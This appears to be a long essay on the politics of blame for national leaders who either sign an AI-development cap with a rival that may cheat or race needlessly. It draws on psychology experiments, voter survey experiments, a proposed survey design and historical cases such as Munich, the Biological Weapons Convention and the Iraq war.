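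Outcome bias hurts a president who signs a sensible agreement and gets a bad result. Signing may have been the better choice given the analysts' odds, but voters who see the blackout would think it was stupid. A president who races faces the same bias if a rushed system fails, so outcome bias makes leaders fear bad results in general. Because the threshold for signing depends only on the ratio r/c, the bias favors racing only if people connect the results of racing to the leader less often than the results of signing.

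Another result from Baron and Hershey suggests that people take into account how the alternative turned out if they are told. In the gambles, participants rated the thinking as better when the option not chosen had turned out badly, and worse when it had turned out well. In an AI race, nobody can show how a rejected agreement would have turned out, so a president who refused one that would have held escapes a comparison that voters would otherwise have made.

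### Dividing the fault

The leader of a race might escape some blame because many others are involved, and experiments on delegation give some support for this. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher put people in groups of four. One person could either give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to themselves and a second person and 1 each to the other two. They could also let the second person choose. Afterwards, one of the other two could pay to punish anyone in the group. When the second person made the unequal choice, they received most of the punishment, and the person who had delegated largely escaped it. People also delegated more often when they could be punished.

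Presidents have to worry about blame from onlookers as well as victims. In *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (2011), the economist Lucas Coffman studied outsiders who could punish a player for keeping money from a poorer one. The outsiders punished less when the player acted through a middleman, even if the middleman was completely passive and the poorer player ended up with less as a result. A president who races to build AI acts through companies that play an active part, deciding how long to test a system and when to sell it.

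*Responsibility Is Divisible by Two, But Not by Three or Four*, a 2011 paper by the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun, reports that when two people caused something, participants gave them shares of responsibility that added up to about 100 percent. With larger groups, the shares added up to more than that, because participants did not reduce each person's share enough. If voters reason this way about a blackout caused by a company, a grid operator, a regulator and a president, the president's share will be bigger than a quarter.

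Leaders who sign an agreement can share the fault too. A US treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, so a president who took an AI agreement to the Senate would share responsibility for it with dozens of senators, some of them from the other party. A president who made the same agreement without the Senate would bear that responsibility alone. The laboratory evidence is therefore a better guide to how the way a leader signs or races affects blame than to which of the two is safer for the leader.

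### Acts, omissions and the normal thing to do

Most people think it is worse to cause harm than to let it happen, a tendency called omission bias. In a 1991 study by Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron, a tennis player wants an opponent to fall ill before a match and knows that an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing will make that happen. In one version, the player recommends the dressing. In another, the opponent orders it unprompted and the player keeps quiet. The intent and the harm are the same in both versions, but many participants thought the recommendation was more immoral. In 2020, Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated the experiment with 313 people, who rated the harmful act as more immoral, and the player as more responsible, by roughly half a standard deviation. This is a moderate effect, so plenty of people judged the silent player just as harshly.

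A government that races to build AI is acting when it orders chips, builds data centers and waives safety rules. But declining to sign a treaty looks like an omission, while signing one looks like an act, so omission bias seems to predict more blame for misplaced trust. Whether people see racing as something the president did or as business as usual depends on what they think is normal.

That can change with circumstances, as Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues showed in a 2002 study of football coaches. They described two coaches who both lost a match, one after changing the team and one after leaving it alone. With no other information, people thought the coach who had made changes would feel more regret. If the team had also lost its previous match, they thought the coach who had changed nothing would feel more. The study measured regret, not blame, but the same logic applies to blame, because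 people expect somebody to act after a failure and find it strange when nobody does.

Caldeira and colleagues cite work by Prentice and Koehler, who argue that people react more strongly to a bad result from abnormal circumstances than to an equally bad one from common circumstances. When there is no AI agreement and everybody is building AI, signing a treaty with a rival is abnormal, so a president who does it stands out. After two serious AI accidents, or if most other countries had joined an agreement, refusing to sign would stand out instead.

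The reversal would be most complete for an agreement that already exists. Suppose Arden and Belmark have kept their cap for ten years, and a new Arden president withdraws because of a false report about a factory. The race that follows is needless, but people can now trace it to a decision the president signed on a particular date. Omission bias would therefore add to the blame for needless racing. So the experiments support the usual form of the asymmetry for the decision to enter a first agreement, but not for the decision to leave an existing one.

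### The last wrongdoer

The most serious objection comes from how people trace causes. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that lawyers and ordinary people trace a harm back to a free and deliberate act meant to cause it, and usually stop there. If someone drops a match in a dry forest and another person pours petrol on the small fire, we say the second person burned the forest down. The psychologists Denis Hilton, John McClure and Robbie Sutton tested this in experiments published in 2007 and 2010. They gave people stories in which a chain of events ended in harm, and people were more likely to name a deliberate act as the cause than a natural event at the same point in the chain.

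Belmark's secret defection came after the signature and was about as free and deliberate as an act can be. People who reason like these participants would probably blame Belmark for the blackout rather than the president. They might pity the president or even rally in support.

If voters moved three quarters of the president's blame to Belmark, c would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. With the loss from each error still at 100, the highest risk of cheating that the president would accept would rise from 11 to 33 percent. At a 30 percent risk, the president would expect 6 units of blame from signing and 7 from racing, and so would sign. The objection is therefore strong enough to reverse the result if it applies only to misplaced trust.

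In the second story, the company's choice to cut its testing also stands between the president's decision and the harm, so it may draw blame away from the president too. If it moves three quarters of the racing president's blame as well, r falls to 0.025 and the limit drops back to 11 percent. The company was careless rather than malicious, so it is probably a weaker shield than Belmark. The racing president's shield would be weakest if the AI system went wrong with no obvious human misconduct, because people seeking someone to blame would have to look further back in the chain of events.

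The law also has an exception that could apply to a trusting leader. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the door unlocked, although the owner's wife had told him to lock it. A thief took her jewelry. The thief was the last wrongdoer, but the court made the decorator pay because he had agreed to keep thieves out. A large part of a president's job is likewise to guard the country against its rivals, so voters can think that Belmark caused the blackout and still blame the president for failing to guard against it.

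A leader who ignored warnings is in the decorator's position. In 2008 experiments by David Lagnado and Shelley Channon, people assigned more blame for an outcome when the person responsible could have foreseen it. But Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that once people know how something turned out, they think it was more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. Baron and Hershey noted that this gives a bad result a second way to damage a decision-maker, in addition to outcome bias, because people who think the result was likely also think the choice was reckless. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch compared this idea with the view that the two biases work separately by asking people to look back on the 2012 London Olympics, and the evidence favored separate effects.

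Warnings will exist in nearly every case, because intelligence agencies watching a rival regularly report suspicious buildings. Suppose Arden's president received 200 such reports in a year, and one concerned the factory. The president had no good reason to single it out, but after the blackout people will focus on that report. A president could prepare for this by publishing the doubts when signing, paying for inspections and stating what Arden would do after a breach. A president who had promised that Belmark could be trusted would find it much harder to use Belmark's dishonesty as an excuse.

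It also matters whom people can punish. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, the victim could punish both the person who delegated and the person who made the unfair choice, and chose to punish the second. Arden's voters can punish only their own president. Some will decide that the president doesn't deserve it, but others may do it anyway because they are angry and have no one else to punish.

### How much a student with $10 resembles a voter

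None of the experiments compares the two errors directly. An experimenter could show onlookers one player who trusted a cheat and another who turned down an honest partner, tell only half of them what the rejected partner would have done, and ask them all how much they blame each player. If onlookers blame the first player more because they cannot see what the rejected partner would have done, the difference in blame should be smaller among those who were told.

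Participants in these studies usually know far more than voters do, including who did what, what the odds were and when the events ended. They still show outcome bias and omission bias, so neither depends on confusion about the facts. The delegation results are harder to apply to voters, because a group of four in a laboratory is very unlike a chain of companies and agencies that takes an inquiry two years to work out. Voters may be unable to follow who did what, or they may give up on the details and blame whoever is in charge.

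Players in a trust game also have no history or political party. Arden's voters would already like or dislike their president before Belmark cheated, and opposition politicians would spend months telling them what to conclude. Survey experiments with scenarios about national leaders come closer to these conditions.

Experience doesn't seem to eliminate outcome bias, so leaders may not behave differently from students. PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* summarizes research in which experienced pilots judged decisions by their results. Lewis and Simmons (2020) cite findings that the bias affects later choices outside the laboratory, such as which players professional basketball coaches select and whether people evacuate before a hurricane. They also give reasons to think that people make the original choice with the later judgment in mind. Leaders would have to do the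 same for blame to change policy.

People in Koehler and Gershoff's 2011 studies were less averse to betrayal when they chose for someone else. A president always chooses for other people, so he or she might be less averse to being cheated than voters are, and might refuse to sign an agreement only because of the voters.

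## Survey experiments on leaders whose overtures fail

Political scientists often study how voters judge leaders by giving randomly assigned groups versions of a short story about a president that differ in one detail, then asking whether they approve of the president. If one group approves much less, the changed detail is almost certainly why. A few of these experiments vary both what the leader did and how it turned out. They come closer than any laboratory game to an election in which Arden's voters judge a president who trusted Belmark.

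### A failed inducement and a failed hard line

Davies and Johns (2016), in *The domestic consequences of international over-cooperation*, asked members of the British public about a country that was becoming a nuclear power and seemed to threaten Britain's security. The British government either offered the country an inducement to change its behavior or took a more hawkish approach. Respondents learned whether the policy had worked or failed before they judged the government.

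Respondents generally preferred successful policies to unsuccessful ones. But when a policy failed, they had more sympathy for a government that had been tough than for one that had offered an inducement. Davies and Johns take this as a reason governments rarely use inducements, since the political risk of failure is too severe. The experiment is good evidence of how the public reacts to failed policies, but it didn't test whether that risk deters governments, since no ministers took part.

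The two failures may also have differed in how much harm they did. A country that builds the bomb after accepting an inducement keeps the inducement too, which a country that defies sanctions never receives. Respondents who imagined that Britain had given an inducement and got nothing in return may have punished the government more because they thought it had lost more, not because they found the error harder to forgive.

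A hawkish policy that fails isn't quite the same as needless racing either. If Britain imposes sanctions and the country builds a bomb anyway, people can easily conclude that nothing would have stopped it. They would then think the government was right to distrust its rival, and find it easy to forgive. To test needless racing, researchers would have to tell respondents that the country had been willing to give up its program for the inducement.

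Offering an inducement also requires less trust in a rival than signing an agreement does. Suppose Arden offers Belmark a shipment of advanced chips if it cancels a training run, and Belmark goes ahead with the run. The offer has failed publicly, but Belmark has not lied. If voters dislike deception in itself, they might be harsher on a president who signed a cap and discovered the factory nineteen months later than on one whose offer was refused.

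### President Richards in the Arctic

In April and May 2017, Mattes and Weeks (2018) ran a survey experiment with 1,200 US citizens about an imaginary President Richards, who would be in office in 2027, when relations with China were very tense, especially over the Arctic. They described Richards as a hawk to some respondents and as a dove to others, and they also varied the president's party. Richards either kept American forces in the Arctic as they were or made a conciliatory gesture by withdrawing troops and canceling exercises.

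Blair and Schwartz later reused the design in *The Gendered Peace Premium* (2021), which includes more of the wording. In the scenario, China's military is as strong as America's, and the gesture removes a third of the American forces in the Arctic. The hawkish president is known for saying that a country that wants peace must prepare for war, and the dovish president for saying that it must behave peacefully.

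Mattes and Weeks measured people's approval right after the president's decision, then told them how China had responded to the gesture and measured it again.

| | Dove | Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the result, compared with keeping the troops in place | Disapproval 35 points higher | Disapproval 12 points higher |
| China takes advantage | Respondents punish the president significantly more than they punish the hawk | Respondents punish the president |
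| China responds with friendship | Respondents still penalize the president | Respondents reward the president |

The middle row matters most for the blame asymmetry. Respondents knew that China had taken advantage of an American gesture, and they still held it against the president, even a hawkish one. This weakens the objection, based on Hart and Honoré's work, that people trace a harm to the last deliberate wrongdoer and stop there. But China had made no promise in this story, and people might direct more of their anger at a rival that signs an agreement and secretly breaks it.

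If the groups were about equal in size, only about 150 people judged a dove whose overture had failed, and another 150 judged a hawk in the same position. That is enough to show which leader suffered more, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Mattes and Weeks (2019) report in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* that hawks keep their advantage whether the overture succeeds or fails.

They also found support for two explanations. People are more confident that conciliation is wise when a hawk chooses it, and they are more likely to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate. The second explanation resembles Schultz's model, in which voters use an overture to work out what kind of leader they have.

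The bottom row is worse for doves than the middle one because a dove who expects to lose approval even if China reciprocates has no popular outcome to hope for. In the threshold model, credit for a successful agreement made a president more willing to sign. If a successful agreement instead brought the president 10 units of blame, as much as needless racing did in the earlier example, even a tiny risk of cheating would be too high. A president who cared only about blame would gain nothing by signing, even if the rival were certain to comply.

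Respondents may have thought the dove would have made the same gesture to any rival and had simply been lucky. Real voters might judge the leader more generously after an agreement has worked for several years than respondents did a few minutes after reading about one.

Blair and Schwartz repeated the comparison of hawks and doves with 2,141 American adults in 2020 and 2021. Before respondents learned the result, conciliation hurt a dove by 12.8 points more than a hawk, compared with 23 points in the original experiment. Judging by the sample sizes, chance alone could explain the difference. Hawks had an advantage in both experiments, and its true size is probably closer to the average of the two estimates than to the better-known 23 points.

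Neither experiment included a scenario in which keeping the troops in place proved to be a mistake. No respondent read, for example, that American and Chinese ships had collided during an exercise, killing sailors, and that China would have withdrawn if Richards had gone first. The results therefore show that misplaced trust lowers a president's approval, and lowers a dove's more, but not that it lowers approval more than needless hostility does.

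An Arctic withdrawal also differs from an AI agreement in ways that could make the penalty larger or smaller. Richards gives something up without getting a promise in return, which may look more naive than signing a treaty with inspectors. But a president can send troops back to the Arctic within months, while a lead in AI might be much harder to recover.

### Leaders without a clear reputation

These stories made it unusually clear whether a leader was a hawk or a dove. Blair and Schwartz cite a 2014 YouGov poll in which about a third of Americans thought Hillary Clinton was a hawk, a third thought she was a dove and a third weren't sure, even though she had already been a senator and secretary of state. Few politicians have even that established a reputation on AI agreements, so many couldn't be sure whether they would get a hawk's protection or a dove's penalty.

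Voters who don't know a leader's reputation may use other clues. In a separate experiment with 892 Americans, Blair and Schwartz left out the labels and varied whether the president was a man or a woman. The penalty for making the gesture to China was 11.6 points larger for a woman than for a man. Republican respondents accounted for most of this gap, which was 23.6 points among them and 6.2 among everyone else. The president's party made no clear difference.

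When Blair and Schwartz told respondents that China had pulled its own forces out, the gap between women and men shrank to 1.7 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Success nearly removed a penalty based on a stereotype, although in the earlier experiment it had not done the same for a president whom the story explicitly called a dove. A president with no known views on AI treaties might therefore gain more from an agreement that works than a president who has campaigned for such treaties.

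Goldfien (2025) argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that hawks have less of an advantage where leaders don't face voters. These results therefore apply much more to an American president than to a Chinese one.

### When voters punish toughness

Other experiments show that leaders lose support for hawkish choices too. Most of them concern audience costs, the support a leader loses by making a public threat and then backing down. They usually compare a president who threatens to use force and then backs down with one who stays out from the beginning. The first president differs from the second both in having broken a public commitment and in having threatened war.

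Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, found that people punish a leader both for inconsistency and for having threatened force at all. They call the second penalty a belligerence cost. In a made-up example, 60 percent of people approve of a president who stays out, 50 percent of one who makes a threat and carries it out, and 40 percent of one who makes a threat and backs down. The usual method compares the first and last figures and would put the penalty for breaking a commitment at 20 points, but 10 of those points are a penalty for belligerence.

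Kertzer and Brutger also found that the penalties vary considerably with a leader's constituency. A president whose supporters dislike confrontation could therefore lose more support by racing than the average voter's reaction suggests.

People may not see an AI race as belligerent. Building data centers doesn't threaten anyone the way sending an army does, and a government can present it as industrial policy. Belligerence costs matter more once a race becomes a military confrontation. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Nomikos 2019) cites a poll in which only 12 percent of Americans supported a preemptive attack on Iran. A president who attacked a rival's data centers to stop it from getting ahead might not be able to count on the public's usual tolerance for toughness.

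People also object when a leader promises restraint and then abandons it. For *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), Levy, McKoy and colleagues divided about 2,200 respondents into six groups and told them about a president's response to an invasion abroad. In some versions the president threatened to intervene and then stayed out, while in others the president promised to stay out and then intervened. Both reversals reduced support for the president, but backing out of a threat reduced it more.

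In some versions, the president said that new information had prompted the change. This reduced the penalty for both reversals, especially for backing out. Respondents even rewarded a president who gave this reason for backing out of a threat.

An Arden president who promised to beat Belmark whatever it took, and then signed a cap, would resemble the president who backs out. That is normally the more damaging reversal, but the president could cite a new development, such as a serious accident at an AI company. A president who leaves an agreement resembles the one who intervenes after promising to stay out. Proof of cheating would be a good excuse for leaving, but a president who quit over a rumor would have broken a commitment with a much weaker excuse. These experiments therefore give some support to the idea that people would blame a leader who started a needless race by abandoning an agreement.

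Nomikos thinks most studies of audience costs overlook competence. Nomikos and Nicholas Sambanis found that people judge leaders largely by whether a crisis ends the way they wanted or expected. Apparent incompetence accounted for a 28 percent drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did. Some of the supposed concern for national reputation also seems to be a general dislike of politicians who change their minds, since American respondents disapproved of foreign leaders who backed down, even though those leaders had not affected America's reputation.

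If voters judge presidents on competence, they should blame a president who trusts a cheating rival because the policy failed. They should blame a president whose AI race ends in a blackout about as much, provided the two errors are equally visible and harmful and voters see the blackout as a failure of the president's policy. This conflicts with the British respondents' greater sympathy for a failed hard line than for a failed inducement, unless they thought the inducement had done more harm or had been more obviously foolish from the start.

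### Respondents who know the ending

Respondents in these experiments learn about a decision and its result within minutes, from a researcher with no reason to mislead them. They don't have to notice a breach, work out which policy led to it or remember who was in office. The experiments therefore remove most of the difference in visibility between being cheated and fueling a race. That difference is the main reason to expect leaders to be blamed more for being cheated, so the asymmetry that remains needs another explanation.

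Respondents still have to guess what would have happened under the other policy, and hawkish assumptions could affect the guess. If an inducement fails, people may suppose that toughness would have worked, but if a hard line fails, they may suppose that an inducement would have failed too. They would then blame the government more for the failed inducement, even though they know the outcome. Unequal harm, dislike of being exploited and suspicion of doves could have the same effect, and the British experiment's main result does not show which of them mattered.

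Any such asymmetry would probably be larger in politics if a rival's cheating became public, and smaller or even reversed if it stayed hidden. The surveys can't show which is more common, because the researchers always revealed the result.

### The AI experiment nobody has run

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people judge a leader after a rival breaks an AI agreement or after an AI race ends badly. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Respondents would read about a fictional president deciding whether to sign an agreement with a rival to cap computing power. Researchers would randomly assign the president's party and put each respondent into one of six groups. Four of the groups would read about a blackout that lasts two days and kills forty people.

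| Group | President's choice | Result | What respondents learn about the cause and the rival | Made-up approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Signs | No blackout | The rival kept the agreement | 60% |
| B | Signs | Blackout | The rival cheated and caused it | 35% |
| C | Races | No blackout | Nothing | 55% |
| D | Races | Blackout | A company's AI system failed after hurried testing | 48% |
| E | Races | Blackout | The same, and an inquiry shows that the race caused the hurry and the rival would have kept the agreement | 35% |
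| F | Signs | Blackout | Nobody finds out who caused it | 52% |

The main measure would be approval of the president on the seven-point scale that Blair and Schwartz used, which researchers can also reduce to the share who approve. With these invented figures, approval falls by 25 points when the rival cheats (A minus B), but by only 7 points when the race goes wrong and people know what they would ordinarily know (C minus D), an asymmetry of 18 points. Subtracting the groups without a blackout removes any general dislike of treaties or of racing, which could otherwise be mistaken for blame.

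When people learn that the race was needless and caused the blackout, the drop in approval from racing grows to 20 points (C minus E), and the asymmetry shrinks from 18 points to 5. In this example, poor visibility explains the other 13 points. If approval in group E were instead the same as in group D, knowing the truth would make no difference and the visibility explanation would be wrong. Group F would show how much approval of a president who signed depends on the cheating remaining secret.

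The story would have to give all respondents the same expectations before they learn the result. Nomikos found that a president's choice can itself change respondents' beliefs about a crisis, since they may assume that the president knows something they don't. One experiment therefore told respondents whether Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. In a survey about a failed overture, everyone could read the same intelligence estimate of a 30 percent chance that the rival would cheat.

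Researchers should also ask respondents to rate separately how responsible the president, the company, the regulator and the rival each were. Teigen and Brun found that the shares of responsibility people assign tend to add up to more than 100 percent, which researchers couldn't detect if respondents had to divide 100 points. Asking whether respondents would vote for the president against a named challenger would show whether lost approval turns into lost votes.

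To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an asymmetry of 10 points, the experiment would need about 780 people in each group. That is about 4,700 in all, four times as many as Mattes and Weeks surveyed. Adding hawkish and dovish presidents would double the total.

Even this design tells people about the harm instead of letting them find it. A second version could show respondents a page of headlines, with the blackout, the treaty and the company's testing schedule mixed in with sports and celebrity news, and let them choose what to read. If few people opened the story about testing, that would be direct evidence that needless racing is harder to notice. Researchers could also ask serving officials to predict the approval figures for each group. Officials who greatly overestimated how much voters punish misplaced trust might avoid an agreement for fear of that punishment.

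## What happened to leaders who trusted or distrusted wrongly

President Richards is hypothetical and loses nothing when survey respondents disapprove. Real leaders have lost or kept office after misjudging a rival, and political scientists have compared how long they lasted. But these researchers could not randomly assign leaders to cooperate or refuse, as Mattes and Weeks could with Richards.

### Leaders whose rivals gave nothing back

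Colaresi (2004), in *When Doves Cry*, studied leaders of countries with an international rival between 1950 and 1990. Some offered the rival cooperation and got none in return, while others took a harder line. The first group was more likely to lose office, and Colaresi describes the evidence as strong. He used event history analysis, which estimates a leader's chance of losing office at each point in time, given that the leader has lasted until then. If the finding is right, leaders have a domestic reason to keep a rivalry going.

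Colaresi calls any leader who got nothing back for an overture a dove, so even a lifelong hawk with one failed overture would count. The finding also resembles Richards's withdrawal from the Arctic more than Belmark's hidden factory, because people can see without an informant that the rival has given nothing.

Leaders also choose when to cooperate. Goldfien cites a 2024 study by James Kim suggesting that dovish presidents pursue diplomacy with rivals when they are comfortably ahead in the polls. If that is common, many of the leaders in Colaresi's data were unusually secure politically, and a typical leader would suffer more political damage than they did. Kim's finding is also some evidence that leaders act on the blame they expect, since a president's lead in the polls doesn't make a rival more honest.

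The rival's choices could distort the comparison in the opposite direction. Suppose half of all leaders are secure, with a 10 percent chance of losing office in the next year, and half are insecure, with a 40 percent chance. Rivals return the cooperation of 80 percent of the secure leaders but only 20 percent of the insecure ones, because they see little point in a deal with someone who may soon be gone. Four in five of the leaders who get nothing back are insecure, and 34 percent of the leaders who get nothing back lose office. Leaders who take a hard line are half secure and half insecure, so 25 percent of them lose office. Failed cooperation therefore appears to raise the risk of losing office, even though nobody in this example blames leaders for it.

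Voters may also turn against doves simply because times are dangerous. In the JOP blog's *The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation Differ for Hawks*, the political scientist Jeff Carter summarizes a study of leaders between 1919 and 2001. Carter found that doves were more likely than hawks to lose office when their country's circumstances, such as a rival or a territorial dispute, made an international crisis likely, but not when a crisis was unlikely. The leaders who took over in dangerous times also tended to be more hawkish than their predecessors.

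Carter's model allows a leader's hold on office to affect the chance of a crisis as well as the reverse, so it handles cause and effect better. But the doves in the study could lose office without having been cheated. In Colaresi's data, some of what looks like punishment for misplaced trust could be a demand for tougher leaders that any danger would have produced. A dovish American president in a tense AI race might lose votes for that reason with or without an agreement.

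### Votes for relief but not for prevention

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether voters reward a government for preventing harm they never see. It compared federal disaster spending with votes for president in more than 3,000 US counties over the five elections from 1988 to 2004, adjusting for each county's usual voting habits and for national swings.

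The president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote where spending on disaster relief rose from $1 to $10 a person. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on votes. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage in one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness, on average.

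Their tests suggest that voters reward only help that goes directly to individuals. Voters rewarded relief such as payments to farmers for lost crops, but not relief that served everyone, such as clearing debris, although anyone could see the results. This counts against the hidden counterfactual, the explanation that people cannot see how bad a flood would have been without flood defenses. Slow results are probably not the reason either, because voters didn't reward preparedness projects that a president began and finished within one term.

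Voters might still reward preparedness, even though its benefit is invisible. The government spent very little on preparedness through direct payments to individuals, and the estimate of how voters respond to those payments is too imprecise to rule out that they reward them as much as relief. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* draws on 2022 research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor to argue that voters are more interested in preparedness than legislators think. Voters could well want prevention when asked about it and then forget it on election day.

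An AI agreement would earn a president little credit under either explanation, because its benefits are hard to see and it pays voters nothing directly. A president who neglected prevention could also recover politically. Damage by itself had no clear effect on the vote in Healy and Malhotra's data, so a president who compensated every household after a blackout might end up more popular than before. Compensation would work after either a rival's sabotage or a rushed product launch, so it weakens the incentive to prevent disasters without making racing politically safer than signing an agreement.

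### Leaders who answer to a party or an army

All of this concerns voters, but most international rivalries involve at least one leader who doesn't face them. Goldfien argues that hawks have an advantage because voters know less about the rival than their leader does, and so go by the leader's reputation. The officials and generals who can remove a dictator usually know foreign affairs well and are often the dictator's source of information, so they can judge an overture for themselves.

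Goldfien therefore expects doves to be better than hawks at ending rivalries when they lead countries without real elections. He examines two cases in which an elected hawk made peace with an unelected dove: Ronald Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev in the 1980s, and Israel's Menachem Begin with Egypt's Anwar Sadat in the 1970s. Gorbachev and Sadat could take bold steps without worrying much about public opinion, and their eagerness for a deal made them attractive partners.

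The two errors may also be more equally visible in a state such as China. Senior party figures who read intelligence reports could learn of a hidden factory that the public never hears about. They might also learn that the rival had been ready to keep an agreement their own leader refused. They could then blame their leader for either error.

It is hard to predict how much that blame would hurt an unelected leader. In 1941 Joseph Stalin dismissed repeated warnings that Germany was about to break its 1939 nonaggression pact with the Soviet Union. The invasion killed millions of Soviet citizens, but Stalin ruled until his death in 1953. Israel kept its peace with Egypt, but Islamist soldiers assassinated Sadat in 1981, partly because he had made that peace.

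### Three rivals that broke their word

The table compares six errors, three of trust and three of suspicion, using the same questions for each. The 2026 war on Iran fits least well, for reasons given below.

| | When did people learn of it? | Could they date it? | Could they tie it to one leader? | Was that leader still in office? | Who paid politically? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust: Munich, 1938** | Within six months | Yes | Yes, Chamberlain | Yes | Chamberlain, after a further failure |
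| **Trust: Biological Weapons Convention, 1972** | After about 20 years | Only the signature | Hardly | No | Nobody |
| **Trust: North Korea, 1994** | After eight years | Yes | Partly, Clinton | No | Nobody lost office |
| **Suspicion: the missile gap, 1957–61** | Within a year of the 1960 election | No | No | Kennedy was | Perhaps the party that doubted the gap |
| **Suspicion: Iraq, 2003** | Within two years | Yes | Yes, Bush and Blair | Yes | Their parties, slowly |
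| **Suspicion: Iran, 2026** | Most people objected within weeks | Yes | Yes, Trump | Yes | Probably Trump's party |

The Munich agreement is the standard warning against trusting a rival. In September 1938 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia, after Adolf Hitler said he had no further territorial demands in Europe. Germany openly broke the agreement in March 1939, when its troops marched into Prague, so detecting the breach required no inspectors.

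Chamberlain stayed in office for almost 14 months after Hitler broke the Munich agreement in March 1939. He promised to defend Poland, and most Britons polled in the first winter of the war still approved of him. He resigned in May 1940 after a failed military campaign in Norway, when many members of his own party refused to support him in Parliament. Munich had already damaged his standing with some of them, but they did not force him out until this second failure.

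Édouard Daladier, the French premier, also signed the Munich agreement. He lost office in March 1940, after France failed to help Finland against a Soviet invasion. Outside France, far fewer people associate Munich with him than with Chamberlain. Chamberlain had flown to Germany three times in two weeks, and newsreel cameras filmed him at the airport holding a paper that Hitler had signed. Historians still argue about whether Britain would have done better to fight in 1938, but that uncertainty has done little to improve Chamberlain's reputation.

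The Biological Weapons Convention is more like an AI agreement. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972, then built an enormous germ-weapons program, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. A defector described the program to British intelligence in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

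By 1992, Richard Nixon, whose government had signed the germ weapons treaty for the United States, had been out of office for 18 years, and Watergate had long since ruined his reputation. No American politician seems to have suffered for trusting the Soviet Union to keep the treaty. One likely reason is the delay. Another is that the weapons never killed any Americans, as far as anyone knows. We can't tell from this case whether voters would have been angry then if the deception had done them serious harm.

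North Korea's case falls between these two. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea froze the reactor that made its plutonium, and the United States promised fuel oil and help getting two reactors less suited to making bombs. In October 2002, American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly working on enriched uranium, another route to a bomb. Bill Clinton, whose government had made the deal, had left office almost two years earlier.

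When North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, the Republican senator John McCain called Clinton's agreement a failure, while Democrats blamed President George W. Bush for abandoning it. Both had a case. The freeze had kept North Korea from making more plutonium for eight years, and production resumed after the agreement collapsed. Even with strong evidence that North Korea had cheated on a specific, dated agreement, Americans disagreed about whose fault the bomb was.

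This weakens one apparent reason for the blame asymmetry, which is that people can recognize betrayal without asking what would otherwise have happened. A leader's supporters can still raise that question in the leader's defense. If Belmark's factory were discovered several years after the signing, Arden's former president would claim that the cap had slowed Belmark down. The next president, who could have ended the agreement, would share the blame for whatever Belmark built afterward.

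### Rivals that were weaker than they looked

In the late 1950s many American politicians, journalists and Air Force officers believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. President Dwight Eisenhower had good reason to doubt the gap existed, but much of his evidence came from secret spy flights he did not want to discuss.

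Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, far fewer than the United States. In October a senior Pentagon official said publicly that America was ahead. Kennedy's approval stayed above 70 percent that autumn, and the United States went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles.

If the missile gap hurt anyone politically, it was Nixon, then Eisenhower's vice president, who lost to Kennedy by about 113,000 votes out of nearly 69 million. Almost anything could have decided a race that close, but voters may have punished the party in power for a Soviet lead in missiles that did not exist. If so, they blamed it for trusting wrongly when it had not.

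The missile gap is the closest of the six cases to a needless AI race. So many people had shared the mistake that nobody stood out as responsible, and they could point to the Soviet Union's own boasts as an excuse. The money bought missiles that many voters were glad to have. Some historians think Soviet inferiority was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962. If so, the American buildup contributed to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War, but Americans credited Kennedy with ending it.

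Distrusting Iraq was a much more visible mistake. In December 2002 Iraq declared that it had no banned weapons, and in March 2003 the United States, Britain and others invaded because their governments didn't believe it. David Kay, who led the search for the weapons, told the Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong." A fuller report that autumn confirmed that Iraq had no stockpiles. The invaders found this out because they had conquered the country and could search it. Rivals in an AI race would not have that opportunity.

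Even so, the blame came slowly. Bush won reelection in November 2004, weeks after the final report on the weapons. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, won again in 2005, though his majority in Parliament fell by about 100 seats. Republicans lost both houses of Congress in 2006, by which time more than 2,800 American soldiers had died in Iraq. Healy and Malhotra cite two 2007 studies that found military deaths hurt an incumbent's chances of reelection. The timing suggests that Americans were angrier about the war's length and death toll than about the original misjudgment.

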